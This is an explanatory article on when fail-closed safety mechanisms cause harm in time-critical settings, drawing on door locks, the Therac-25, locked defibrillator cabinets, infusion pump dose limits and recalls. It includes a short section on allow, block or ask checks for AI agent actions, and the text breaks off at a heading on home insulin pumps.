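# When failing closed causes harm in time-critical AI deployments

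## What does failing closed mean, and why is it the usual default?

A safety mechanism fails closed when it blocks or stops an action because a check has failed, a part has broken or it cannot determine whether to allow the action. It fails open when it lets the action go ahead in the same circumstances. Designers have to choose between the two for almost any device that controls access to something dangerous or valuable, from a login screen to a railway signal. They usually choose failing closed, and they are usually right to. Failing closed does harm when someone needs the blocked action quickly, as has happened with hospitals, railways, aircraft, power grids and driverless cars. AI agents, which take actions through tools or equipment instead of only answering questions, are now subject to the same kind of checks.

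An electric door lock is a simple example of the choice. Someone has to decide in advance whether the door will lock or unlock when the power goes out. A vault should stay locked, or a thief could open it by cutting a cable. A fire exit should unlock, because a fire can cut the power while people may still be inside.

The lock trade calls the fire exit's lock "fail safe" and the vault's "fail secure". *Fail Safe vs. Fail Secure Electronic Locksets* (2020), a technical bulletin from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), uses the same terms. NIH laboratories for animal research and dangerous microbes get fail-secure locks, provided that people inside can still leave. This is possible because a fail-secure lock only secures the outer side of the door. When the power is off, the card reader in the corridor doesn't work, but the push bar inside does. The same door can therefore fail closed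 for people entering and fail open for people leaving.

American rules leave little discretion over exits. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) requires exit doors to be free of any device that could restrict emergency use if the device fails. It allows employers to lock people in only in mental, penal or correctional facilities, and only with supervisors continuously on duty and a plan for getting everyone out. The 2021 International Building Code, quoted by the door-hardware blog iDigHardware in *Fail safe or unlock upon loss of power* (2024), requires certain electrically locked doors to unlock automatically when power fails. In a letter about one research building, OSHA (1981), the federal workplace safety regulator, objected even to an electronic button that people had to press before the panic bar would work. Someone in a smoke-filled room might never find the button.

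### The case for refusing

Computer security uses nearly the same phrase for the opposite behaviour. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder used "fail-safe defaults" to mean that a system refuses access unless it finds a reason to grant it. They credited the idea to E. Glaser, who had suggested it in 1965.

Saltzer and Schroeder called a wrongful refusal "a safe situation" because people detect it quickly. If a programmer makes an error in a mechanism that lists who may enter, the likely result is that someone who belongs on the list can't get in. That person complains, and an administrator fixes the list. But if the mechanism lists who may *not* enter, an error lets in someone who should have stayed out, and nobody complains. Saltzer and Schroeder added that the designers of a large system will have thought too little about some of the objects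 they are protecting, and a default of refusal covers whatever they overlooked.

Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that this and their other principles "serve best as warnings", not as laws. They also counted an intruder blocking legitimate users as a security violation, alongside theft and tampering. A later article, *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, illustrates the fail-closed principle with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders can't use to enter and insiders may use to leave only in an emergency.

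The best-known example of what happens without a dependable block is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). It could treat tumours with either electrons or X-rays. In X-ray mode, the electron beam ran at about 100 times the current used in electron mode, because a cone-shaped filter that evened out the beam also absorbed most of it. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode. If the high-current beam came on without the filter in place, the patient received nearly its full force.

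Radiation therapy machines like the Therac-25 traditionally had electromechanical interlocks that kept the beam off unless the turntable was in position. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software checks instead. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive overdoses (Leveson and Turner, 1993, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*). A hospital physicist estimated that the first patient had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads, compared with a typical treatment dose of about 200. In its safety analysis, AECL had put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong mode at four in a billion, without justifying the number.

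The Therac-25 case is useful because an earlier machine, the Therac-20, contained the same software error that Leveson and Turner connect with the two overdoses in Tyler, Texas, but also had hardware interlocks and injured no one. The comparison is unusually clean, although it covers only one of the errors involved, and they warn against attributing an accident to a single cause. AECL had to add hardware safeguards to the Therac-25 after a recall in 1987. The practice of relying on software continued, and thirty years later Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

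The Therac case also complicates the argument for blocking more, because the machine already stopped frequently. After a serious fault it went into "treatment suspend" and needed a full reset. After a lesser one it went into "treatment pause", and the operator could resume up to five times by pressing a single key. One clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate faults on some days. An operator involved in one of the overdoses testified that she had become insensitive to the messages.

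In Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, a Therac-25 radiation therapy machine shut down five seconds into a woman's treatment and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed the key to resume, as was normal practice, and the machine kept pausing until the fifth pause triggered a suspension. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads. Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL to make dose-rate faults trigger suspensions rather than pauses. AECL instead cut the permitted retries from five to three.

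### The assumption of a harmless safe state

Failing closed makes sense if a system has a safe state and can stay in it while someone finds out what went wrong. A safe state is a condition that the system falls back to because its designers consider it harmless, such as a beam switched off, a file kept closed or a train stopped.

Shutting a machine down can become harmful if the shutdown lasts too long. When a woman in Hamilton came for her 24th session on the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, a refusal to run that afternoon would probably have done her very little harm. But from February to August 1987, the US Food and Drug Administration had the manufacturer, AECL, tell customers not to use the Therac-25 for routine therapy, and six months without radiotherapy could harm a patient far more than a missed afternoon. Leveson and Turner concede that there is no simple answer to when a regulator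 should forbid a device that is also saving lives.

In a cardiac arrest, the safe state lasts less than a minute. In ventricular fibrillation, the treatable form, the heart quivers instead of pumping, and a defibrillator has to shock it back into rhythm. *Association Between Delay to First Shock and Successful First-Shock Ventricular Fibrillation Termination* (Stieglis, Verkaik and colleagues, 2024) followed 3,723 Dutch patients whose collapse someone saw. Each additional minute between the emergency call and the first shock was associated with a 6% relative drop in the probability of leaving hospital alive. About half the patients survived, and for someone with a 50% chance, one more minute would lower it to 47%. If the loss compounds, as the statistical model assumes, five more minutes would lower it from 50% to about 37%.

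The study is observational, and patients who waited longer may have differed in ways that the adjustments for age, sex, place and time of day did not capture. But the shocks also became less effective with delay, ending the fibrillation in 93% of patients who got one within six minutes and 75% of those who waited more than sixteen. *Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Pagnoni, Bolognesi and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an older study of collapses in Las Vegas casinos, 74% of patients survived when the shock came within three minutes, and 49% when it came later. Cell injury begins 60 to 90 seconds after the circulation stops, so almost any delay does harm.

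Some communities keep their public defibrillators in cabinets with locks that fail closed. To open the cabinet, a rescuer calls the emergency number and gets a code from the ambulance service. A rescuer who forgets the code has to call again. Resuscitation Council UK's *A consensus statement on AED cabinets*, last updated in August 2024, cites incident reports in which the lock delayed rescuers or kept them out because the code was unavailable or wrong. The council recommends unlocked cabinets.

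On the available evidence, locking a defibrillator cabinet has very little benefit. Bray, Oonyu and colleagues (2024), in *AED accessibility (benefits and harms of locked AED cabinets)*, reviewed ten studies for the international committee that coordinates resuscitation guidelines. Most found theft and vandalism below 2%. The only study to compare locked and unlocked cabinets found theft rates of 0.1% and 0.3%, respectively. Two simulations found that locks and other security measures slowed retrieval significantly. The reviewers advise against locking.

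The ambulance service of Western Australia disagrees with the advice, or at least thinks it too general. It runs a network of more than 10,000 registered defibrillators, 28% of them available around the clock in combination-lock cabinets. *Locked vs. unlocked AED cabinets* (Didcoe, Pavey-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports that in 2023 bystanders there had applied a community defibrillator's pads before the ambulance arrived in 43% of public-place cardiac arrests where crews attempted resuscitation. In *Reply to locked vs. unlocked AED cabinets*, two of the reviewers, Bray and Perkins (2024), granted that they had found no data linking open access to more use or better survival, but pointed out that locked cabinets are also subject to theft and vandalism.

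Nobody has measured deaths from locked cabinets. The case against the locks is an inference from two findings, that locks cause delays and that delays cause deaths. The inference is still strong, and the Australian figures don't weaken it much because they include no unlocked network for comparison. They do show that a locked system can work when the ambulance service runs it well.

The cabinets also show a gap in the 1975 argument. Saltzer and Schroeder could expect people to notice a wrongful refusal quickly because people use computer accounts every day, but hardly anyone opens a defibrillator cabinet. A wrong code can go unnoticed in the ambulance service's records until someone tries to open the cabinet in an emergency.

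### Errors, delays and ways past a block

A check can block an action that was right and needed, such as fetching the defibrillator (a false stop), or fail to block one that was wrong, such as firing the X-ray beam without its filter (a missed stop). Making a check stricter usually reduces missed stops but increases false ones. Hamilton shows how false stops can also lead to missed ones once operators no longer trust the check.

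A false stop may block an action entirely or only delay it. A rescuer who forgets the code is delayed, while one who has the wrong code may be refused. The difference is large for a bank transfer, but it shrinks as waiting becomes more harmful. If permission arrives after the patient has died, the delay has done as much harm as a refusal.

Blocks also differ in whether the user can override them. *Making Healthcare Safer III* (Hall, Shoemaker-Hunt and Hoffman, 2020) describes two common types in hospital infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a vein at a programmed rate. A soft limit triggers an alert that the nurse can dismiss without changing the dose. The user cannot override a hard limit at the pump, so the pump will not deliver the dose until someone programs a different one.

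An interlock prevents an action until set conditions hold, like the turntable switches that kept older radiotherapy machines from firing. A lockout, such as the combination lock on a defibrillator cabinet, stays in force until someone with the right tool or authority clears it.

An override is a permitted way for a person to proceed despite a block. One example, from the NIH bulletin, is a key that lets emergency crews through a fail-secure door. Emergency access is an override that many people can use in an emergency, with a log and a review afterwards. It is commonly called "break-glass", after the pane in front of an alarm or a key. Breaking real glass can cause injuries. In one survey in the review by Bray and colleagues, 24 of 45 first responders had been hurt, most of them while breaking the glass to reach a cabinet key.

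### Allow, block or ask

An AI agent's actions pass through a similar gate. Suppose an agent looks after a company's servers, and at three in the morning the payment system starts to fail. The agent decides to undo the evening's software update and submits a proposal naming the tool and the exact command. Before anything runs, a separate check reviews the proposal. The check may be a fixed list of permitted commands, a small program trained to recognise dangerous ones, or a second AI model that also reads what the agent has been doing. It allows the action, blocks it, or sends a human a confirmation request, which the human must answer before the agent can proceed.

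An AI system that asks a human for confirmation fails closed until the human replies, because it doesn't act while it waits. The designer must still decide whether the system should proceed or refuse if no reply comes, or if a check crashes or returns no verdict. Whether it is best to proceed, refuse or ask in a given case depends on how the harm of refusing compares with the harm of waiting.

Delays arise in three places, one of which is the automatic check. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted a system to check every access to every object, and were sceptical of saving time by reusing old answers. An agent that follows the same rule has to wait for a check at every step. A two-second check barely delays a single command, but it adds nearly seven minutes to a job of 200 commands.

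The wait for a person is usually longer and much harder to predict. The engineer on call has to wake up, read the request, work out what the agent was trying to do and judge whether it is sensible. An engineer who approves the request without reading it saves most of that time, but does what the operator in Hamilton did.

Recovery after a block is the easiest of the three to forget. The agent has to find out why it was blocked and look for a permitted way to reach the same goal, or hand the job to a person, who must first work out what the agent has already done. The block may also come when the agent is halfway through the job. If the check allows the agent to shut down the faulty version of the payment system but then blocks the command that starts the old version, the company has no payment system, which is worse than if the agent had never begun.

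## When have drug-dose limits and order blocks delayed needed treatment?

Hospitals run automatic checks on drugs at two points. When a doctor orders a drug, software compares the order with the patient's other drugs. When a nurse sets up an infusion pump to deliver the drug, the pump compares the dose with the hospital's limits. Either check can block the drug, and the patient then waits until someone changes the order, gets permission or works around the block.

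Nobody knows how often dose limits and order blocks delay needed treatment. An ethics board stopped one randomised trial early because of such delays. Pump logs record thousands of refused doses, but they don't show whether the patient needed the dose or what the nurse did next.

### From a programmed dose to a refusal

A "smart" infusion pump holds a drug library, a list of the drugs the hospital infuses, with dose limits for each. A hospital team usually writes the library. The Joint Commission's *Optimizing smart infusion pump safety with DERS* (2021), a safety alert from the body that accredits many American hospitals, explains that the limits can vary by ward or type of patient, so a newborn and an adult get different ones.

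The nurse picks the care area, the drug and its concentration, then enters the patient's weight and the dose. The pump converts the dose into a flow rate. For example, a 70-kilogram adult on the sedative propofol at 30 micrograms per kilogram per minute needs 2.1 milligrams a minute, or 126 milligrams an hour. Propofol usually comes at 10 milligrams per millilitre, so the pump has to run at 12.6 millilitres an hour.

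The pump compares the dose with up to four limits before it starts: a soft and hard minimum, and a soft and hard maximum. If the hospital has set the soft maximum at 50 micrograms and the hard maximum at 80, a dose of 30 passes. A dose of 60 produces a warning, and the nurse can confirm the dose, change it or cancel. If the nurse types 300 by mistake, the pump will not run until someone enters a dose below 80.

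ECRI, a non-profit that studies the safety of medical technology, describes one such mistake. A doctor believed a patient's propofol was running at 30 micrograms per kilogram per minute, but someone had programmed 30 millilitres an hour. The patient's blood pressure dropped and needed drug treatment. In a 70-kilogram adult, that flow rate would deliver about 71 micrograms per kilogram per minute, which would have produced only a warning under the limits above.

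The pump compares numbers and has no information about why the patient is getting the drug, so it can't distinguish a rare treatment that calls for ten times the usual dose from a misplaced decimal point.

### The Philadelphia trial

The clearest evidence that a block can delay treatment comes from a test of computerized drug ordering. Warfarin stops blood from clotting, and patients who take it with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. Pharmacists at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania already phoned clinicians who ordered the two together, but some clinicians went ahead anyway. In August 2006, Brian Strom and colleagues began testing a stronger measure, a block in the ordering computer, at two of the university's hospitals.

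*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes how the researchers randomly assigned almost 2,000 clinicians, most of them resident physicians, to get either the usual phone call or an on-screen block. The block was a "nearly hard stop" that a clinician could get past by phoning the pharmacy or by entering that the antibiotic was meant to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that threatens people with weak immune systems. Clinicians entered that reason for only seven alerts. Penn Medicine, which runs the hospitals, called the override method "deliberately inconvenient".

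The block made clinicians less likely to reorder the drug within ten minutes, as the researchers wanted. They did not reorder it in that time after 57.2% of the 194 alerts, compared with 13.5% of the 148 orders in the comparison group that would have set off the alert. The effect was greatest in the first three months and then declined steadily, but the two groups still differed at the end.

The university's ethics board had first questioned whether the trial was ethical, because its members were so sure the block would work that they did not want to withhold it from half the clinicians. The board later ended the trial early because four patients in the block group had treatment delayed or missed. One got the antibiotic three days late. Another, who was critically ill, did not get a preventive course of it that they should have had. Two went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for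 three.

The four patients' records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, and Penn Medicine said that none of the four was harmed. But the alerts involved only 52 patients, so about one in thirteen had a treatment delayed or missed. Three days without warfarin usually does no damage but occasionally leads to a stroke, so four patients are far too few to show that such delays are safe.

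The alert's wording may have contributed to the delays. It prohibited the combination "except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. A clinician ordering warfarin saw only an instruction to stop the antibiotic first, with no exception for a patient who urgently needed warfarin and could not stop the antibiotic. Two of the four delays were in warfarin treatment, which is consistent with this explanation, although Strom and Schinnar don't attribute any of the delays to the wording.

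The trial's measure of success was also flawed, because it counted a desired response when a clinician gave up on a drug the patient needed and didn't reorder it within ten minutes. The 57.2% therefore includes both prevented errors and abandoned treatments, and the researchers found the abandoned treatments only because they looked for them every month. Saltzer and Schroeder's expectation that people would soon notice a wrongful refusal doesn't hold well on a hospital ward, because the system refuses a busy junior doctor, and the patient who goes without the drug may never have heard of the order.

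Strom and Schinnar concede that the trial did not settle whether the block did more good than harm. Answering that would have required reviewing the records of patients who received both drugs and counting the bleeds. The hospitals went back to relying on the pharmacist's phone call. According to Penn Medicine, about 300 of their patients a year still got both drugs, sometimes for good reason, as with some patients who have HIV.

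### What the limits prevent

Hard limits on pumps also stop some very large errors. In *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care*, Melton, Timmons and colleagues (2019) reviewed three years of pump records from a Cincinnati neonatal intensive care unit. The pumps had blocked 160 doses above the hard maximum, the largest about 29 times the maximum. Nurses had misplaced decimal points or confused two drugs running at the same time.

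The researchers examined 20 of the refusals. Fifteen were real discrepancies, and the other five appeared to come from nurses priming the pump, which means running the drug through the equipment before treatment. Priming can take an hour at the slow rates newborns need, so nurses set the pump to two to four times the dose and finished in 15 to 30 minutes. They told the researchers they did this because patients needed the drugs urgently. Five cases from one unit are too few to show how common this is, but they are a rare documented example of hard limits stopping nurses who were hurrying for a good reason.

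In *Optimization of intelligent infusion pump technology to minimize vasopressor pump programming errors*, Vadiei, Shuman and colleagues (2017) studied pumps delivering vasopressors, which raise dangerously low blood pressure. They compared 19,377 pump entries from before five hospitals added upper hard limits with 46,303 from afterwards. The share of alerts that they classed as effective rose from 23.0% to 37.3%. Doses above the soft limit exceeded it by an average of 95%, down from 188%. Because alerts became slightly rarer overall, the number of effective alerts rose less steeply than their share, from about 11 to about 15 per 1,000 entries.

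The smaller overshoots are good evidence that the limits reduced the size of errors. The rise in effective alerts is weaker evidence, because researchers often count an alert as effective if the nurse then changes or cancels the dose, and a hard limit leaves the nurse no other choice within the drug library. By that definition, adding hard limits will increase effective alerts even if some of the refused doses were right.

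Sutherland, Gerrard and colleagues, in *The impact of drug error reduction software*, tried to assess the doses that pumps refused. In a year of data from two English hospital trusts, pumps refused 6,067 doses for exceeding a hard maximum. *Smart IV pumps prevent drug errors, but are not routinely used* (Addelman, 2022), a University of Manchester press release, reported that experts had found 89% of these doses unlikely to harm anyone, and that the pumps had prevented 668 moderate to severe errors.

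Both numbers are correct, but the experts did not review all 6,067 doses. The researchers first set aside 4,652 doses that were less than twice the limit. After looking at a sample, they judged that these were rounding, small discrepancies or "appropriate dose escalations". A panel of twelve pharmacists rated the remaining 1,415 and put 747 in the category of little or no harm. Those 747 and the 4,652 set aside earlier make up the 89%.

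The appropriate escalations were false stops, and Sutherland and colleagues don't count them separately. A refusal of a slightly rounded dose, which may have delayed a nurse by a few seconds, looks the same in the logs as a refusal of an increased dose for a patient who was getting worse, which could have had much more serious consequences.

The benefit is also uncertain. The pharmacists thought that 110 of the refused doses could have caused permanent disability or death, and the press release described these as 110 lives probably saved. The pharmacists saw only the drug, the clinical area, the dose and the limit. They assumed that the infusion would have run until the next scheduled check of the pump, though a nurse might have noticed the error sooner. The pump's manufacturer, Becton Dickinson, also funded the study. Even so, the 668 errors amount to about two in every 1,000 infusions that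 used the library, and a hospital would want to prevent them.

In at least one group of cases, the staff were in a hurry and the limit was probably right. These cases involved phenytoin, a drug that stops seizures. The hospitals had set their pumps to give it over at least 20 minutes, in line with international guidelines. Of the refusals that the pharmacists rated severe, 32 came from attempts to give a full gram in five minutes. Sutherland and colleagues attributed these attempts to local habit.

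Research on blocks in ordering systems has a similar gap. In 2018, Powers and colleagues at Yale published a systematic review of 32 articles on hard-stop alerts, which TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* summarises. Between 79% and 88% of the studies found an improvement, depending on whether they measured the process of care or patients' health. In three of the four studies that compared hard stops directly with soft ones, the hard ones did better. None compared how often the two kinds led to adverse events, which is what a hospital would most need to know when choosing between them. A newer systematic review, *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, still cites the Philadelphia delays in warning of unintended consequences.

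### High-dose insulin for poisoning

Calcium channel blockers are common drugs for high blood pressure. An overdose slows and weakens the heart. It also suppresses insulin release, so the heart burns fats, which it uses less efficiently than sugar. One treatment is a very large dose of insulin, with enough sugar to keep the patient's blood glucose from falling too low.

For a diabetic emergency, doctors commonly start insulin at about 0.1 units per kilogram of body weight per hour. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *High Dose Insulin Therapy for Calcium Channel Blocker Poisoning* (2012), which the hospital's poison centre last updated in April 2026, sets the starting rate at 1 unit per kilogram per hour and raises it by 1 unit every 15 minutes until the heart responds. Some doctors go as high as 10 units per kilogram per hour, 100 times the common starting rate for a diabetic emergency.

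A hard maximum below 1 unit would block the first dose. A somewhat higher maximum would allow treatment to start but block a later increase, after the patient had already failed to respond to lower doses. Going from 1 unit to 10 takes nine increases over two and a quarter hours.

The amount of fluid is another problem. *Use of Concentrated Insulin in the Management of Calcium Channel Blocker Overdose* describes a 73-year-old woman weighing 69.9 kilograms who received 10 units per kilogram per hour for about 17 hours. At the ordinary concentration of 1 unit per millilitre, that dose requires 699 millilitres an hour, or nearly 12 litres in total. Her doctors switched to a solution 16 times as strong, which reduces the flow to about 44 millilitres an hour. A pump library that lists only the ordinary concentration has no correct entry for the stronger solution.

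Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Calcium Channel / Beta Blocker Overdose Cheat Sheet* describes a change to the hospital's pump library. After an intensive-care patient there had needed more than 350 units of insulin an hour, toxicologists, nurses and pharmacists reviewed the case. The hospital then added a separate insulin entry, "BB/CCB overdose", with two concentrations, the stronger of which requires a toxicologist's approval. The ordinary insulin entry stays first in the list. Vanderbilt gave the risk of fluid overload as its reason, and the document mentions no refused dose.

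A hospital can create a separate entry that allows the unusual dose up to a set ceiling, and keep the strict limits on the ordinary entry. But someone has to foresee the need, and Vanderbilt added its entry after the patient's case. The pumps that Sutherland and colleagues studied could hold only 100 drugs per care area, and staff at both trusts said this restricted what they could include. New entries can also be slow to reach the pumps. Alamer and Alanazi (2023), in *The Impact of Smart Pump Technology in the Healthcare System*, cite a study of 49 hospitals in which eleven health systems had update delays of 22 to 192 days. They also report that nurses sometimes pick the wrong entry when the library has several for the same drug. Here, that mistake could mean that a diabetic patient's dose is checked against limits meant for treating a poisoning.

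Even this treatment may warrant some kind of check. The poison centre notes that no clinical trial has established the best dose, and that more than 1 unit per kilogram per hour may make things worse in some patients who have taken amlodipine or nifedipine, two of the drugs in the group. The woman who received 10 units had taken amlodipine. A warning that prompted a call to a toxicologist might help such a patient, provided the insulin kept running during the call.

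### Why incident reports are scarce

Published incident reports of a hard limit blocking an urgent dose are hard to find. Neither the safety bulletins of the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American non-profit that collects reports of drug errors, nor MAUDE, the US Food and Drug Administration's public database of device problems, contains a clear example. Such cases could be rare, but hospitals' reporting systems are poorly suited to catching them, so reports would be hard to find even if the cases were fairly common.

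FDA's *Infusion pump risk reduction strategies* asks staff to follow their hospital's procedure when a pump may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. Reports of other pump problems to the agency are voluntary. A pump that refuses a dose above its limit is working as its makers intended, so a nurse has no fault to report. If the patient then gets worse, the illness is an obvious explanation, and few people would think to blame a five-minute delay at the pump. (Pumps that stop in the middle of an infusion on a false alarm are a different matter, because staff can see that something has gone wrong.)

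*Types and Frequency of Infusion Pump Alarms and Infusion-Interruption to Infusion-Recovery Times* describes pumps that log every breach of a soft or hard limit as a "near-miss". A needed dose that the pump wrongly refused therefore appears in the hospital's statistics as an error that the pump caught, so more false stops make the drug library look more useful.

Reporting is poor even for plain mistakes. Clinicians told ECRI that they fairly often type a number into the wrong field on a pump but usually don't report it, and that these errors don't appear in the pumps' periodic reports either. Participants at a summit on infusion devices held by the FDA and AAMI, an American standards body for medical equipment, called the national data on adverse events incomplete and inadequate. The lack of reports is therefore weak evidence that hard limits rarely delay urgent treatment. The Philadelphia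 researchers found their four cases by reviewing patients' records, and hospitals could review records in the same way to find cases where pumps refused doses.

### Leaving the drug library

A nurse can usually still start an infusion after the pump rejects a dose. The Joint Commission explains that the nurse can enter an acceptable dose or program a "basic infusion" outside the drug library. In basic mode, the nurse sets the flow rate by hand and the pump applies no dose limits, not even hard ones. The nurse doesn't have to name the drug, so the log may not show what the patient received.

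Many infusions bypass the pump's drug library. The Cincinnati unit, which Melton and colleagues considered a good performer, ran 13% of its infusions in basic mode. *Twelve-Month Review of Infusion Pump Near-Miss Medication and Dose Selection Errors* covers about 1.4 million infusions at one hospital, about 26% of which bypassed the library. In the two English trusts, the share was 42%, or 55% after Sutherland and colleagues left out chemotherapy, plain fluids and a few other products. In a randomised trial that Alamer and Alanazi describe, nurses skipped the library for about 70% of infusions of propofol and 60% of infusions of insulin, both of which can kill in overdose.

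Most programming outside the library has nothing to do with a refused dose. The Cincinnati nurses used basic mode partly because their library lacked many of the fluids they gave. *Data-based program management of system-wide IV smart pump integration* reports that programming outside the library rose at Parkview Health, an American hospital group, during the COVID-19 pandemic, when travelling nurses had arrived and nobody had yet added some new treatments to the library.

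Alamer and Alanazi list emergencies among the reasons nurses bypass the library, alongside work pressure and the belief that the risk is low. *Nurses’ workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, a review of research on how nurses get round rules and equipment, found that giving patients care on time was one of the most common motives. Nurses were also more likely to break a rule if they thought following it was riskier. Nobody seems to have counted how often a nurse meets a hard limit, cancels and starts the same drug again in basic mode. Melton and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen and that it would make alerts look more effective than they are.

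Doctors work around blocks in ordering systems. In one study in the Yale review, clinicians avoided a chemotherapy note template because of its hard stops. In another, the researchers suspected that users were entering false data to stay below the threshold for a block. False data can mislead the next person who reads the record, so this workaround may cause harm long after the patient has received the drug.

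Leaving the pump library is dangerous because it removes far more protection than necessary. Suppose a poisoned patient needs insulin at 10 units per kilogram per hour and the library blocks that dose. The nurse can give it in basic mode, but the pump will also accept 100. The Joint Commission describes how someone on a busy ward programs a pump outside the library and enters the wrong flow rate, seriously injuring the patient.

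Forbidding basic mode could block needed treatment, because some patients need drugs or doses that no library contains. The Joint Commission urges hospitals to use the library routinely but does not require it for accreditation. Hospital Prescriber's Letter's *Safe Use of Smart Pumps* advises hospitals to reconsider soft and hard limits that push staff into dangerous workarounds, and to make sure the limits cover the full range over which doctors may adjust a drug. If nurses regularly leave the library to get past a hard limit, it would probably be safer to replace it with a soft limit at the same dose and set a hard limit well above it. The higher limit would still protect against a typing error if a nurse dismissed the warning.

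## When have medical devices locked or stopped while patients depended on them?

A dose limit can keep an infusion pump from starting, and a sensor can stop the pump partway through a treatment if it registers a blockage or air in the tubing. Since 2023, several manufacturers have recalled pumps that stopped even though nothing was wrong with the tubing, and they have received reports of many injuries and at least one death. Security measures such as stricter logins and antivirus scans may also have delayed hospital care, but the evidence for that is weaker.

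### Why a pump stops itself

An infusion pump stops and sounds an alarm when the tubing is blocked or has air in it, and a nurse has to find the problem and restart the pump. A forgotten clamp between the fluid bag and the pump causes an upstream occlusion, which keeps fluid from reaching the pump. A kink between the pump and the patient causes a downstream occlusion, which makes pressure build up in the tubing. If the pump kept pushing, the patient could get a sudden extra dose when the kink came undone. A large air bubble in the bloodstream can block the circulation.

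If the pump stops when the line really is blocked, it does little harm, because the drug isn't reaching the patient properly anyway. But if the line is clear, stopping interrupts the drug, which is what the alarm is meant to prevent.

How much an interruption matters depends on the drug. Most patients can go without a saline drip for half an hour. But vasopressors keep blood pressure up, and the body clears noradrenaline, a common one, within minutes. A patient in severe shock can therefore lose blood pressure soon after the pump stops, leaving the heart and brain with too little blood. FDA's *B. Braun Medical, Inc. Recalls Infusomat Space Large Volume Pump* warns that interrupting such a drug can be life-threatening.

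Blockage alarms also take longer when the drug flows slowly. Suppose the tubing can take up half a millilitre of extra fluid before the pressure reaches the alarm limit. The pump delivers that much in 18 seconds at 100 millilitres an hour, but takes half an hour at 1 millilitre an hour. A manufacturer can lower the limit to shorten the wait, but then smaller rises in pressure, such as when a patient bends an arm, will also stop the pump.

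BD, which makes the Alaris pump, found that some of its tubing sets performed worse than it had told hospitals, mostly at rates under 1 millilitre an hour or with small single doses. One possible result is a late blockage alarm. According to Newsroom America's *FDA Early Alert Issued After Cardinal Health Updates Instructions for Presource Packs* (2026), the danger is greatest for newborns, children and critically ill patients, who are more likely to get drugs at these rates. BD had reported no serious injuries or deaths by August 2026.

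Some of the BD sets with problems had check valves, which let fluid through in only one direction. On another company's pump, the Ivenix, adding a check valve at low flow rates can set off blockage alarms, according to FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Ivenix Infusion System (IIS), Large Volume Pump* (2025).

### Baxter's fix and its withdrawal

In December 2021, Baxter warned hospitals that its Spectrum pumps could appear to be running while delivering too little of a drug, or none. This could happen if a nurse restarted a pump after an upstream blockage alarm without fully clearing the blockage. The pump might not alarm again, and its screen would still show the programmed rate. The recall covered 277,450 devices, according to FDAnews' *FDA Provides Update on Baxter's Recall of Sigma Spectrum Infusion Pump*. Over five years, Baxter had received 51 reports of serious injury and three of death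 that "may have resulted" from badly set-up tubing or incompletely cleared blockages.

Baxter then wrote new software, and the upgraded pumps gave more false alarms for upstream blockages. In June 2023 the company recalled 22,769 of them. FDA's *Baxter Healthcare Corporation Recalls SIGMA Spectrum Infusion Pumps with Master Drug Library* lists 131 complaints, three serious injuries and no deaths. The nursing publication ONS Voice lists 134 reports, probably because it adds the three injuries to the 131 complaints.

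The FDA confirms that the upgrade was the fix for the missing alarms. Because it also caused false alarms that stopped pumps unnecessarily, Baxter had technicians put the old software back while it looked for a version that avoided both problems. With the old software, pumps could again fail to stop when they should, so hospitals had to return to the earlier advice about pumps that might not alarm.

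A rough calculation gives some support for the reversal. The missing alarms led to 54 reports of injury or death among 277,450 pumps in five years, or about 0.4 a year per 10,000 pumps. The false alarms led to three such reports among 22,769 pumps. Hospitals can't have used the upgraded software for much more than a year and a half, so the rate was roughly 0.9 a year per 10,000 pumps.

But three reports are very few, and with only one the comparison would reverse. None of the three involved a death. Staff also probably report a larger share of false alarms than of silent failures to deliver, because false alarms are easier to notice. We therefore can't tell from the public figures which version was safer.

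### B. Braun and Smiths Medical

A hardware fault in B. Braun's Infusomat Space pumps could let static electricity build up in a pressure sensor and trigger false blockage alarms, according to RecallCheck's copy of an FDA record, *Infusomat Space Infusion System/ Large Volume Pump, Product Code 8713050U*. B. Braun alerted customers in September 2023. The FDA reported 51 complaints, one injury and one death, and the trade news site MedTech Dive put the number of pumps at 10,655.

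B. Braun planned to replace the sensors and asked hospitals, until then, to use the affected pumps only for low-risk drugs or to have a second pump available. When it added a few dozen more pumps to the correction in August 2024, it also advised staff to power down any pump with frequent false alarms for 48 hours, according to FDA's *Infusion Pump Correction*. A hospital with plenty of pumps can do that easily. A patient on a vasopressor most needs the second pump, because a nurse can switch to it without first working out whether the alarm is real.

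Smiths Medical's CADD-Solis is a portable pump that hospitals often use for pain relief. In April 2025 the company warned that the pump could raise a false upstream alarm if staff attached new tubing, filled it with the drug and then waited more than an hour before the next dose. The pump won't start or resume until someone clears the alarm by removing and reattaching the tubing. FDA's *Infusion Pump Recall* lists no reports of serious injury or death. This is plausible because the pump mostly delivers painkillers and the fault was predictable. It occurred only with certain tubing and settings, so staff who knew about it could prepare.

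Recall notices are good evidence that pumps stopped when they should not have, and sometimes of why, but poor evidence that a stop injured a particular patient. Someone on a vasopressor is already gravely ill and might have died even with a working pump. To link B. Braun's false alarms to the reported death, an investigator would want the pump's log and the patient's blood pressure record, to see whether the pressure fell just after the pump stopped and recovered when it restarted. The notice includes neither record, only the count. Baxter (2023) is similarly careful, calling the three injuries it reports "potentially associated" with the false alarms.

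### Insulin pumps that stopped at home

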